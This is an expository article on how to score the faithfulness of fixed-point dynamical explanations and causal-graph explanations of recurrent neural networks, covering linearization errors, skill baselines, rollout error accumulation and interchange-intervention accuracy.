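# Scoring the faithfulness of dynamical and causal-graph explanations of recurrent neural networks

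## What are the two kinds of explanation, and what does it mean to score them?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries what it has kept from earlier items in a vector of activity, its hidden state. Write h for the hidden state and x for the input vector. Apart from a readout that turns h into an output, the whole network is then one rule, the update F:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

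Engineers have used such networks for speech and text, and neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. Training adjusts the weights inside F until the outputs are right, but it does not show how the trained network gets them right. Researchers in two traditions have tried to explain how. Some treat the network as a dynamical system and describe the states where its activity settles and how activity flows between them. Others look for a causal graph, a small model of named variables and the rules that determine their values from one another, and claim that the network computes it. The two groups score their explanations differently, and the scores are hard to compare.

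The flip-flop task is a simple example that helps to distinguish the two kinds of explanation. An input line is mostly silent but occasionally carries a brief pulse of +1 or −1, and the output must hold the sign of the last pulse until the next one. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) trained a 1,000-unit network on three such lines at once, so it had to store any of eight memories and keep each line from disturbing the others.

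For a single line, the dynamical explanation goes like this. The network has two stable states, one for "last pulse positive" and one for "last pulse negative", with a boundary between them. A pulse pushes the hidden state over the boundary, and the activity then relaxes into the stable state on the far side. The causal graph has a memory variable M and a pulse variable P. A pulse overwrites M; in silence the old value carries over:

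M(t+1) = P(t) if P(t) ≠ 0, and M(t) otherwise.

The output copies M. Both accounts sound right, and for many networks both may be.

### Fixed points and the dynamics around them

A fixed point is a hidden state h* that the update leaves unchanged under a constant input, so that F(h*, x) = h*. A slow point is one that the update leaves nearly unchanged. The smallest network that can do the flip-flop task has one unit:

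h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + 3x(t))

where tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In silence (x = 0) this network has three fixed points, at 0 and at about +0.96 and −0.96.

What matters next is how the network responds to a small displacement from a fixed point. The Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives ∂F_i/∂h_j: its entries give the change in each unit at the next step per unit of change in each unit now. If d(t) = h(t) − h* is a small displacement, then in silence

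d(t+1) ≈ J d(t).

A second Jacobian, taken with respect to x, adds the effect of inputs. The resulting first-order approximation of the network around one or more fixed points is called the linearized model, and it can be solved with ordinary linear algebra.

An eigenvector of J is a direction in which J only scales a displacement, and the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. (Complex eigenvalues add a rotation.) Over k steps, J multiplies a displacement along that direction by λ^k. The displacement shrinks toward zero if |λ| < 1, grows if |λ| > 1 and roughly persists if |λ| ≈ 1. A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, and it is a saddle if some are below and some above. In the one-unit network, J is a single number, 2(1 − h*²). At ±0.96 it is about 0.17, so each step removes most of a small displacement. At 0 it is 2, so small displacements double each step, and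 this unstable point is the boundary between the two memories.

An eigenvalue λ can be converted into a memory span, the time constant τ = |1/ln|λ||, which is the number of steps in which a displacement shrinks (or grows) by a factor of e. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a τ of 1.4 steps, and 0.99 gives about 100. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, computed time constants for a network that classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average review was about 175 words long. So only a few directions could carry information from the start of a review to its end. The network's fixed points lay along a curve, an approximate line attractor, and positive and negative words moved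 the hidden state in opposite directions along it.

In the update form used here, F is the next value of the state. Sussillo and Barak instead use F for the state's velocity, and so does *The effects of the post-delay epochs on working memory error reduction*, a modelling study of short-term memory. In this velocity form, a fixed point is a state where F is zero, and stability requires negative eigenvalues instead of eigenvalues smaller than 1 in magnitude. An eigenvalue of 0.5 therefore marks a stable direction in the update form but an unstable one in the velocity form.

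To find fixed points in a large network, researchers minimize the squared distance between h and F(h, x), starting from many states that the network visits during its task. Running the network until it settles would find only the stable ones. On the three-line flip-flop, Sussillo and Barak started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Two had four unstable directions and "no obvious utility", and the remaining sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. To check that the saddles played a role in switching between memories, they took one transition and raised the size of the input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. Larger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle until, past some size, the state moved to the other memory. This is better evidence than the map of fixed points alone, because it shows that the network behaves as the map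 implies on inputs it doesn't normally receive.

The theoretical support for this approach is modest. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) cites the Hartman–Grobman theorem, according to which a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearization near a hyperbolic fixed point (one where, in the update form, no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1). The theorem covers a neighbourhood of unknown size and gives no bound on numerical error. It doesn't apply to an ideal line attractor, which has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, although Smith and colleagues report that this has caused no major trouble in practice.

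### Variables, rules and interventions

The causal tradition starts instead from a structural causal model, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the values of the others. The mechanisms determine the arrows of the graph. An arrow runs from Y to X, making Y a parent of X, if changing Y alone can change the value that X's mechanism returns.

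An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. For example, do(M(3) = +1) deletes the rule for M at step 3, puts +1 in its place, and lets every other rule run as before. This sets M(3) without requiring the history that would normally produce that value. If we instead selected runs in which M(3) happens to be +1, every run would have had a positive pulse earlier or started out positive, and that history could also have affected other parts of the network.

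The claim that a network computes a certain graph relates two causal models. The network is the low-level model, with its units as variables, and the proposed graph is the high-level model. Geiger and colleagues connect them with an alignment map, which assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables and translates the group's values into a value of that variable. Some units may belong to no group, and some settings may have no translation. Since networks often spread one quantity over many units, the framework also allows an invertible change of coordinates, such as a rotation of the hidden state, before grouping.

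The graph is an exact abstraction of the network if two procedures give the same result for every intervention in the set under consideration. The first applies the intervention to the network, runs the network and translates the result into the graph's terms. The second translates the intervention, applies it to the graph and runs the graph.

In the one-unit network, the obvious alignment map takes the sign of h. With no input, this map works for any hidden state except 0. For example, if h is set to 0.3 in a run that was storing −1, the map translates this as do(M = +1). The graph then keeps M at +1, and the network climbs to +0.96. The map also works for full pulses, since 2h + 3 is positive for every h above −1 and a pulse of +1 therefore overwrites any stored value. It does not work for a half pulse. Starting from −0.96, an input of 0.5 raises h only to about −0.39, and h then slides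 back to −0.96, because switching the stored value takes an input of about 0.64. The graph's prediction is wrong here if it counts any positive input as a pulse, and it makes no prediction if it allows only inputs of −1, 0 and +1. The dynamical explanation covers this case without any addition.

### The unrolled network as a causal graph

A network with feedback can be written as an ordinary acyclic causal model by unrolling it in time. Each time step gets its own copy of the variables, h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on, and its own input x(t). Every h(t+1) then has exactly two parents, h(t) and x(t), and no arrow runs backward in time. The definitions above therefore apply to the unrolled network without changes.

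Its one peculiarity is that the same mechanism, F, applies at every time step. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of how neural networks compute and learn, lists this repetition among the reasons recurrent networks resemble the models of computational neuroscience. Because F repeats, a good high-level graph should also use the same rule for M at every step, and the alignment map should stay the same too. Fitting a separate map for each step makes a weaker claim and leaves far more room for an accidental fit. Setting h(5) changes the state at one step and leaves F to govern what follows, whereas changing a weight inside F changes the mechanism at every step.

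Geiger and colleagues analyse a similar case, the bubble sort algorithm, which repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbours that are out of order. Their causal model has a row of variables for each pass, and the same rules link each row to the next. Once the list is in order, further passes change nothing. They then merge the rows into a model with loops, whose equilibrium is the sorted list. For a recurrent network under constant input, merging all the copies of h into one variable likewise reduces the model to the single equation h = F(h, x), whose solutions are exactly the fixed points. Fixed points, the central object of the dynamical tradition, can therefore be represented in a causal model too. However, the solutions alone do not show which fixed points are stable. In the one-unit network, h = 0 and h = ±0.96 all solve the equation, but the slightest noise drives the state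 away from 0.

One causal graph can also fit networks whose dynamics differ. The graph for three memory lines is three copies of the graph for one, whichever network implements it. Sussillo and Barak's network had 26 fixed points. Smith and colleagues trained a gated network on a similar task, jointly with a linear approximation of itself, and found eight fixed points, all only marginally stable. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports that networks trained on the same task share the topology of their fixed points even where their weights differ widely. That claim seems safer for the stable states than for the boundaries between them. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) compared small piecewise-linear networks on two- and three-bit flip-flops with an idealized grid of fixed points. The networks recovered the stable memory states however they had been trained, but even the best group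 recovered only about 55% of the expected saddles with two bits and 41% with three.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches how the network produces its behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the forecast. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the program, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should leave out human ratings of explanations. The tests should also leave out human-provided correct answers, because a faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. This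 caution matters for the flip-flop because most engineers would build one with two stable states and a boundary between them, so that account is plausible before anyone has looked at a network.

Matching the network's input-output behaviour is also not enough. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) treats stable states on either side of a boundary as necessary for the one-bit task, which is a little too strong for delays of limited length. For example, a network could reset h to +1 or −1 at each pulse, let h decay by 1% per step, and read out only its sign. Its output would be correct for as long as the magnitude of h exceeded the noise, yet its only stable state would be at zero. The causal graph is right about this network and the account with two stable states is wrong, even though the outputs match those of a network that has two stable states.

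Judging by accuracy alone can favor a stand-in that has no connection to the network's internals. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the linearized version of their sentiment network classified reviews much worse than the network itself, while a linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the network. Geiger and colleagues raise the same objection to LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a complex one's outputs near a given input. LIME gives the same explanation for any two models that behave alike, even if they work differently inside.

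Perfect faithfulness is too much to ask, though, because an explanation loses information by simplifying and will therefore fail on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that hunting for such counterexamples has become unproductive, and they call instead for degrees of faithfulness, which may vary with the model, the task or the region of inputs. The half pulse is one such counterexample; it limits the graph's scope without making the graph useless. Geiger and colleagues turn the idea of degrees into a formula with three open choices: a measure of how close the network's translated state is to the graph's state, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the average, that summarizes the results. Any such score depends on all three choices, so it is hard to interpret when they aren't reported.

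### Why the usual scores do not line up

The dynamical explanation predicts continuous hidden states, while the causal graph predicts discrete outcomes of interventions, so the first is usually scored by a distance between vectors and the second by the proportion of correct predictions. The test sets also differ. Trajectory scores usually draw on states that the network reaches in ordinary runs, while interventions can create states that it never reaches in those runs. The scores have different chance levels too. Guessing one evenly balanced bit succeeds half the time, and guessing three at once succeeds one time in eight. A distance between hidden states has no such natural baseline, and if the state barely moves between pulses, predicting no change already gives a tiny error. An error of 10% is therefore not necessarily equivalent to an accuracy of 90%.

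There are four candidate scores:

- Trajectory scores measure how far predicted hidden states stray from the network's own, over one step or over a long run on the explanation's own predictions, or else how much of the variance in those states the explanation accounts for.
- Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which the network gives the output that the causal graph predicts, after part of the hidden state in one run has been replaced with its value from another run.
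- Perturbation prediction tests forecasts of the network's later states or outputs after an experimenter has changed its activity or its weights.
- Causal Abstraction Error (CAE) is a graded measure of the mismatch between explanation and network over a sample of interventions, including interventions on parts of the network that the explanation leaves out.

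## How is a fixed-point or linearized model scored against the network's trajectories?

Before researchers can score a map of fixed points, they must turn it into a rule for computing the next hidden state. They search for the fixed points, build a linear approximation of the network at each one, and choose which approximation to apply to the current state. How they do each step affects the score.

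### Searching for fixed points

The search minimizes

q(h) = (1/N) ||h − F(h, 0)||²

where N is the number of units and ||·|| is the length of a vector. So q is the average squared movement of a unit in one step without input. The optimizer adjusts h, not the weights, until q stops falling, and each starting state yields at most one candidate.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran this search on sentiment networks of four architectures, including the LSTM (long short-term memory), whose gates control what the network keeps and discards. They accepted every point with q below 10⁻⁸ and found about 500 per architecture. The square root of q is the typical distance a unit moves in one step, so this threshold limits that distance to 0.0001. Over a 175-word review, the movement adds up to less than 0.02, so treating these slow points as fixed introduces little error. A memory that had to last 100,000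 steps would need a much stricter threshold.

There is no standard way to set the cutoff. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) uses the same 10⁻⁸ for networks that classify users' requests, and reports saddles in every one. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) instead keeps the 100 slowest of about 1,000 candidates for each memory period, so it always returns 100 points, however fast they move. Maheswaranathan and colleagues got similar results with other thresholds, but the threshold can change the number of fixed points found. When Smith and colleagues relaxed the tolerance for their three-bit memory network, additional marginally stable points appeared between the original eight.

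The search can also miss fixed points, and no number of restarts proves that the list is complete. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for low-rank networks whose units have piecewise-linear responses. In the simplest case, N units divide the space of hidden states into as many as 2^N regions, and the network is exactly linear within each. Solving one linear system per region would find every fixed point, but 100 units could require about 10³⁰ systems. If the weight matrix has low rank R, the activity stays in an R-dimensional subspace that crosses far fewer regions, at most 5,051 for 100 units and rank 2. LSTMs and other gated networks don't have this structure, so the numerical search remains the usual method for them.

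### From fixed points to a forecast

At each fixed point h*, researchers compute the Jacobian J (the recurrent Jacobian) and the one with respect to x (the input Jacobian, B). The forecast for the next state uses the fixed point nearest to the current one:

ĥ(t+1) = h* + J (h(t) − h*) + B x(t)

For a slow point, this formula omits a small term, F(h*, 0) − h*, whose length is √(Nq). With 100 units and q = 10⁻⁸, the length is 0.001, which is negligible as long as the other terms are much larger.

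The one-step error is ||h(t+1) − ĥ(t+1)||, where ĥ(t+1) is the linearized model's forecast from the network's true state h(t). Dividing it by ||h(t+1)|| gives the relative error. In a rollout, the linearized model starts at h(0), receives the same inputs as the network, and computes each later forecast from its own previous one. The rollout error after k steps is ||h(k) − ĥ(k)||.

For the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a relative one-step error of around 10% across many test reviews. This figure measures the error of many local linear models rather than a single one, because the test could switch to a different one of the roughly 500 fixed points at every word. Over many steps, the small errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged. The researchers concluded that, in practice, no single linearized system can replace the LSTM.

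### The "no change" baseline

Whether 10% is a small error depends on how far the state moves in a step. For example, the one-unit flip-flop network, h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + 3x(t)), might receive alternating pulses of +1 and −1, one every 20 steps. At the stable points, ±0.96, J is about 0.17 and B about 0.25. When a pulse of +1 arrives at −0.96, the network jumps to +0.80, but the linearized model predicts −0.71. The model misses every switch, yet its mean relative one-step error is only 9.5% because its predictions between pulses are nearly perfect.

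A forecast of no change, ĥ(t+1) = h(t), has a mean relative error of 12% on the same run. Most of the linearized model's apparent accuracy therefore comes from the state usually staying where it is. Dividing by ||h(t+1)|| hides this, because the state vector can be long even when the state barely moves. If the state moves by 2% of its length per step, a forecast of no change has a relative error of about 2%, even though it uses no information about the dynamics. Units with high constant activity make the problem worse, since they lengthen the vector and are trivial to predict.

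The remedy is to divide by the error of the "no change" forecast instead:

skill = 1 − Σ ||h(t+1) − ĥ(t+1)||² / Σ ||h(t+1) − h(t)||²

where the sums run over all test steps. A skill of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means no improvement on "no change", and a negative value means that the linearized model does worse than assuming no movement. The linearized flip-flop has a skill of 0.27.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not compare the linearized model's error with the error from predicting no change in the state, but another of their measurements suggests that this comparison matters. They started the network from states it had visited during the test reviews and ran it without input. Its movement per step, relative to the length of the state vector, approached zero within a few steps and was often small from the start. Predicting no change would be less accurate on real reviews, because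 words move the state. But without knowing how much less accurate, we cannot tell whether a 10% error is a large improvement over that baseline or hardly any.

### Two meanings of variance explained

Papers on network dynamics often report the percentage of variance explained, but the phrase can refer to two unrelated quantities.

One describes where the hidden states lie. Principal component analysis finds the k directions along which the states vary most. Let h_k(t) be the closest point to h(t) in the subspace with those directions, and let h̄ be the mean state. The variance explained by the subspace is

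1 − Σ ||h(t) − h_k(t)||² / Σ ||h(t) − h̄||²

In the Yelp LSTM, the top two or three components explained about 90% of the variance. Computing this figure involves no prediction, and shuffling all the hidden states in time would destroy the dynamics without changing the figure.

The other quantity concerns movement. Let Δh(t) = h(t+1) − h(t) be the true change of state, Δĥ(t) = ĥ(t+1) − h(t) the change that the linearized model predicts, and m the mean of the true changes. The variance explained in the state change is

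1 − Σ ||Δh(t) − Δĥ(t)||² / Σ ||Δh(t) − m||²

If the mean change is zero, this equals the skill score above. It is also easy to confuse with the variance explained in the next state itself, which is usually much higher because it gives credit for persistence. On the flip-flop run, the scores are as follows:

| Score | Linearized model | "No change" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean relative one-step error | 9.5% | 12% |
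| Variance of the next state explained | 87% | 83% |
| Variance of the state change explained | 27% | 0% |
| Mean relative rollout error | about 100% | about 100% |

The rollout error is so high because the linearized model, when run on its own predictions, never leaves the stable point where it started. Its state is therefore close to the network's for half of the run and on the wrong side for the other half.

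A subspace can also explain most of the variance and still miss part of the computation. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) revisits the sentiment task to examine how a network handles phrases such as "not bad". Shuffling the words of each review cut the network's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, to nearly that of a model that ignores word order, so a few points of accuracy depended on context. Words such as "not" and "extremely" pushed the hidden state off the line attractor, and it took 5 to 10 steps to return. While the state was off the attractor, the network responded differently to the next word. These excursions lay outside the top two principal components, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found them only by looking for words after which B changed substantially.

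They then removed the direction of the line attractor from the states that followed such modifier words and ran a new principal component analysis on those states alone. Two components explained 96.2% of their variance. The percentage thus depends heavily on which states the analysis includes, and a rare but important movement adds little to the total variance over all words.

This work also points to a weakness of linearization. In a model linearized around one fixed point, the final state is a sum of separate effects, one per word, so "bad" has the same effect whether or not "not" comes before it. Switching to the nearest fixed point doesn't help much, because the fixed points lie on the line attractor and the changed response to "bad" occurs away from it. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added context effects to a word-counting model, the model recovered more than 90% of the network's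 advantage over word counting alone.

### How small errors accumulate

The gap between the one-step and rollout scores has a simple derivation. Write F̂ for the linearized model and e(t) = h(t) − ĥ(t) for the rollout error as a vector. Adding and subtracting F̂(h(t), x(t)) gives

e(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)) − F̂(ĥ(t), x(t))
= [F̂(h(t), x(t)) − F̂(ĥ(t), x(t))] + [F(h(t), x(t)) − F̂(h(t), x(t))]
≈ J e(t) + r(t)

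The second bracket is r(t), the fresh one-step error. The first bracket equals J e(t) exactly if h(t) and ĥ(t) use the same fixed point. If they use different ones, it also contains the difference between two linear models. Starting from e(0) = 0, after k steps

e(k) ≈ J^(k−1) r(0) + J^(k−2) r(1) + … + r(k−1)

The linearized model therefore carries each new error forward just as it does a real input. Along a direction with eigenvalue 0.5, a constant error r per step levels off at a total of 2r. The slowest direction of the sentiment network has a time constant of about 1,000 words, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.999, so the total after 175 words is about 161r. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, the typical total would be only about 12r, so a small consistent bias can add up to more than larger random errors. The network stores the review's sentiment along this slowest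 direction, so the accumulated error may explain why the linearized LSTM classified so badly despite its modest one-step error.

*Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) proves an exact version of this recursion for a linear predictor of a physical system, and notes that the rollout error need not grow at every step because the errors are vectors and may cancel. *SJEPA* (2026) gives a worst-case bound. If each step adds an error of at most δ and the model never stretches the distance between two states by more than a factor of L, the error after k steps is at most δ(L^k − 1)/(L − 1), or kδ when L = 1. This bound is often loose for recurrent networks because L can exceed 1 even if every eigenvalue of J has magnitude below 1. A matrix whose eigenvectors are not at right angles can stretch some displacements before it shrinks them.

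The first-order approximation has limits over long runs. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) reconstructed the rollout error of a visual planning model from its one-step errors and local derivatives. The unexplained share of the error grew with rollout length.

*Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the rollout error does not make the one-step error redundant. The paper compares neural networks that simulate fluid flow with a direct numerical simulation, and separates the fresh error at each step from the error that the true dynamics carried forward. Unlike r(t) above, the fresh error starts from the state that the network itself predicted. One network's fresh errors added up to more than those of a variant with a longer input history, yet its rollout error was lower in almost every test case. This was possible because the true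 dynamics can shrink existing errors and because fresh errors can partly cancel old ones.

In another of their networks, some runs broke down after step 140, including 50 of 256 in the worst test case. Between steps 60 and 100, these runs had almost the same rollout error as the runs that stayed stable, but their fresh error was consistently higher. These networks are fluid solvers, but the same separation is easy to compute for an explanation of a recurrent network, because the true update F is available and can start from any state the explanation predicts.

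### What the Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees

None of these error measures follows from the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which excludes fixed points with an eigenvalue of magnitude exactly 1. (For a discrete update, the standard version also excludes eigenvalues of zero.) Around any other fixed point, it guarantees that in some neighbourhood a continuous and reversible change of coordinates φ turns the network's dynamics into the linear dynamics:

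φ(F(h, 0)) = J φ(h)

States that approach or move away from the fixed point in one system therefore correspond to states that do the same in the other. But φ may stretch or bend the space, so distances and speeds need not match. The theorem can support a claim such as the point being a saddle, but it can't show that a forecast is accurate to within 10%.

When an eigenvalue is exactly 1, the terms that the linearization leaves out can determine whether a small displacement shrinks or grows. For example, the updates h(t+1) = h(t) − h(t)³ and h(t+1) = h(t) + h(t)³ both have a fixed point at 0 with J = 1, so they have the same linearization, in which any displacement stays constant. But starting from 0.1, the first system falls to about 0.05 in 175 steps, while the second passes 0.5 after about 50.

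An ideal line attractor has an eigenvalue of 1 along the line, where every point is a fixed point. A trained network usually has something like 0.999 instead, so the theorem applies, but perhaps only in a tiny neighbourhood. For example, h(t+1) = 0.999h(t) + h(t)³ has a stable fixed point at 0 and two more fixed points at about ±0.03. The linear system has only one, so the equivalence must fail before the state reaches ±0.03. Linearizing around a line attractor therefore has to be justified by measured errors.

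### Training the linear model with the network

Smith and colleagues tried to reduce those errors by changing how the network learns. Their Jacobian switching linear dynamical system (JSLDS) addresses two problems with the standard method: the nearest fixed point isn't always the right one to use, and rollouts diverge. It has its own state a(t) and a small auxiliary network E, which looks at a(t) and picks the point around which to linearize:

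p(t) = E(a(t))
a(t+1) = p(t) + J (a(t) − p(t)) + B (x(t) − x*)

Here J and B are the Jacobians of the recurrent network at p(t), and x* is a reference input, usually zero. The recurrent network and the JSLDS train together to minimize the sum of four losses. Two are task losses, one for each system. The third penalizes movement at p(t) so that p(t) becomes a fixed or slow point, and the fourth penalizes the distance between a(t) and h(t).

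Smith and colleagues tested this on the three-bit memory task and on a task in which a context signal determines which of two noisy inputs the network must add up. They trained ten networks per method from different random weights and measured relative error on held-out trials of 25 steps. The JSLDS had substantially lower error on both tasks, even though its test was harder. It ran through whole trials on its own predictions, while the standard method restarted from the true state at every step.

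However, the two methods were explaining different networks. On the memory task, joint training changed the fixed points, even when it started from the weights of a network that had already learned the task. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the jointly trained network being easier to linearize. That is useful for anyone who wants an interpretable network, but it doesn't make the JSLDS a better explanation of the original one. The context task is stronger evidence for the JSLDS, because joint training left the fixed points there much the same. The model is also more complex than its linear steps suggest, since p(t) depends on E, a two-layer nonlinear network.

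In a third test, Smith and colleagues used the JSLDS inside a model of recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. The JSLDS had the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every step of every trial, so one linear system was enough. The failure of a single linear system for the sentiment LSTM therefore does not generalize to all recurrent networks.

### Linearizing before or after the nonlinearity

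A network can have more than one linearized model at the same fixed point. In a standard recurrent network, each unit adds up its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function g such as tanh. We can describe the state by the sums z or by the outputs h = g(z). Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023) worked out how the two linearized models relate in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks*. If W is the matrix of recurrent weights and D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes of g at the fixed point, the recurrent Jacobian is WD for z and DW for h.

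The two matrices can look different, since D scales the columns of W in one and the rows in the other. But they have the same eigenvalues, and multiplying a displacement in z by D gives the corresponding displacement in h, so the two versions describe the same trajectories to first order.

Linearizations in z and h represent the effect of inputs differently. An input adds to z before the nonlinearity, so its immediate effect on z is the same in every context. After the nonlinearity, D scales the input's effect on h, and D changes if a context signal moves the fixed point. An analysis of z therefore cannot show that a context changes the network's immediate sensitivity to an input. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo worked with h, where such changes are visible.

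The choice can also change the score greatly, because the two versions agree only for small displacements. In terms of z, the one-unit flip-flop is z(t+1) = 2 tanh(z(t)) + 3x(t), with stable points at about ±1.92. A pulse of +1 at −1.92 moves z to 1.08, and the linearized model predicts this exactly because the input enters the equation linearly. The next prediction uses the linearization around the fixed point at +1.92 and is off by about 12%, after which the error nearly vanishes. On the same run as before, the mean relative one-step error falls from 9.5% to about 0.6%, and the variance explained in the state change rises from 27% to more than 99%. The rollout now follows every switch. The network and its fixed points are the same in both cases, so a published score needs to be accompanied by the name of the linearized variable. Gated networks such as the LSTM will not show this exact effect,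 because their inputs also control the gates.

### Why metrics give different verdicts

In *Data-Based Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Capobianco, Chialva and Rotstein (2026) argue that this kind of disagreement is to be expected. They study how to judge a model reconstructed from noisy recordings of an unknown system. They point out that each metric measures certain attributes of the data and gives them certain weights, so one model can be better than another on one metric and worse on a second. There is also no universal threshold for a small error, since an error that is acceptable for a chaotic system may be unacceptable for one that settles to a single stable point.

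One experiment tested whether common metrics give a perfect model a good score. It used simulations of a noisy oscillator and a noisy version of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. For each system, one run served as the target, and 25 more runs from the same starting point stood in for perfect reconstructions. Three standard distances measured how much each run's histogram of visited values differed from the target's. For the oscillator, the distances were never close to zero and varied by about 20–30% around their mean. For the Lorenz system they varied more, and some ordinary runs scored twice the average distance. A perfect model could therefore score well or badly depending on the run.

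Capobianco and colleagues propose a test that checks whether the target's histogram falls within the range of histograms the model produces, and then whether it deviates from their median in a consistent direction. The test isn't decisive either, because at moderate noise levels it accepted some wrong models whose long-run cycle matched the target's. These models differed from the target only in how fast they returned to the cycle after a disturbance.

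Most trained networks in this literature are deterministic given their inputs, so random variation between runs is less of a problem for them, but the point about weights still applies. A histogram ignores the order of events, so a model of the flip-flop that switched at random moments, but at the right average rate, would match the network's histogram and still hold the wrong memory half the time. This failure would show up in the rollout error. For a chaotic network, however, the rollout error can be misleading, because even a tiny initial error grows until the forecast is no closer to the true state than a state picked at random from the run, no matter how well the model captures the dynamics.

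## How is a causal graph scored with interchange interventions?

To score a causal graph, researchers create new hidden states by combining parts of two runs, whereas trajectory scores use only states that the network reaches by itself. In an interchange intervention, they replace part of the hidden state in one run, the base, with the value of the same part in another run, the source. If that part stores one variable of the graph, the network should then behave as though only that variable had changed.

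### One swap, step by step

Take the three-line flip-flop, whose graph has the memory variables M₁, M₂ and M₃, and suppose that an alignment map assigns certain directions of h to M₁. One test of the map and the graph goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the base inputs. At step 40, say, it stores +1, −1, +1.
2. Run it on the source inputs, which leave it storing −1, +1, −1.
3. Choose a time step for the swap in each run, here step 40 in both.
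4. Replace the M₁ part of the base's h with the source's value and leave the rest of h alone.
5. Let F run on from the edited state with the base's remaining inputs, and record the outputs.
6. Make the same change in the graph. With M₁ set to −1 and the other memories untouched, the graph predicts −1, −1, +1 until the next pulse.

The swap succeeds if the network's output matches the graph's on all three lines. The second and third lines matter as much as the first, because a swap that also changed M₂ would show that the chosen directions hold more than M₁.

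Over n swaps, the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[network's output after swap i = graph's output after swap i]

where 1[·] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. A network can do its task perfectly and still have a low IIA, as the Stanford AI Lab notes in an introduction to the method, because the task never requires it to handle a state assembled from two runs.

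### What counts as chance

Whether an IIA of 50% is good depends on which pairs of base and source runs are tested. If the directions assigned to M₁ have no influence on the flip-flop's output, swapping them leaves the base's output unchanged. That output is still correct whenever base and source agree on M₁. With evenly balanced memories, this happens in half of all random pairs, so an irrelevant part of h gets an IIA of 50%. Replacing the whole of h produces the source's output, which is correct only when the two runs agree on both M₂ and M₃, or 25% of the time.

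If the experimenter keeps only pairs that differ in M₁, the irrelevant directions score 0% and the whole-state swap still scores 25%. Only the intervention distribution has changed, not the network or the graph. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a swap that has no effect, computed on the same pairs.

Once line 1 receives a new pulse, both the network and the graph overwrite M₁, so the rest of the run can't be used to test the swap. A score averaged over single output steps would therefore rise if the experimenter recorded for longer.

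### Searching for the alignment

An interchange intervention requires finding the part of h that stores M₁. Single units rarely store it cleanly, and trying groups of units one after another is slow and can miss a variable spread over all the units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the hidden state before swapping.

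They give the example of a linear network that computes "p and q" from two inputs that are 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the sum of the units exceeds 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, a graph that stores p and q separately predicts that copying p from the source changes the output to "true". Copying the first hidden unit's value raises the sum from 0.60 to only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". But if the experimenter first rotates the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, its first coordinate is exactly p. Copying that coordinate from the source raises the sum of the hidden units to 1.88, and the output changes as predicted.

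In general, R is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates (or reflects) h without changing lengths or angles. The experimenter decides how many of the rotated coordinates belong to the variable. If S is a diagonal matrix with ones for those coordinates and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix, the edited state is

h_new = Rᵀ [ S R h_source + (I − S) R h_base ]

DAS starts from an arbitrary R and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimize

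loss(R) = − Σ log p(y*)

where the sum runs over training pairs, y* is the output that the graph predicts after the swap, and p(y*) is the probability that the network gives it. The network's weights and the graph stay frozen. The search can therefore only find directions that already have the right effect on the output; it can't teach the network a new one. The size of the subspace remains a setting, so researchers usually try several.

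Geiger and colleagues tested the search on a feed-forward network that detects whether two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal. Their graph computes whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. With a layer of 16 units, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, while the best alignment from a search over groups of neurons reached 60%, where chance is 50%. The DAS figure is the best of three runs and was measured on the training pairs, so it shows that a suitable rotation exists but not how well the search generalizes.

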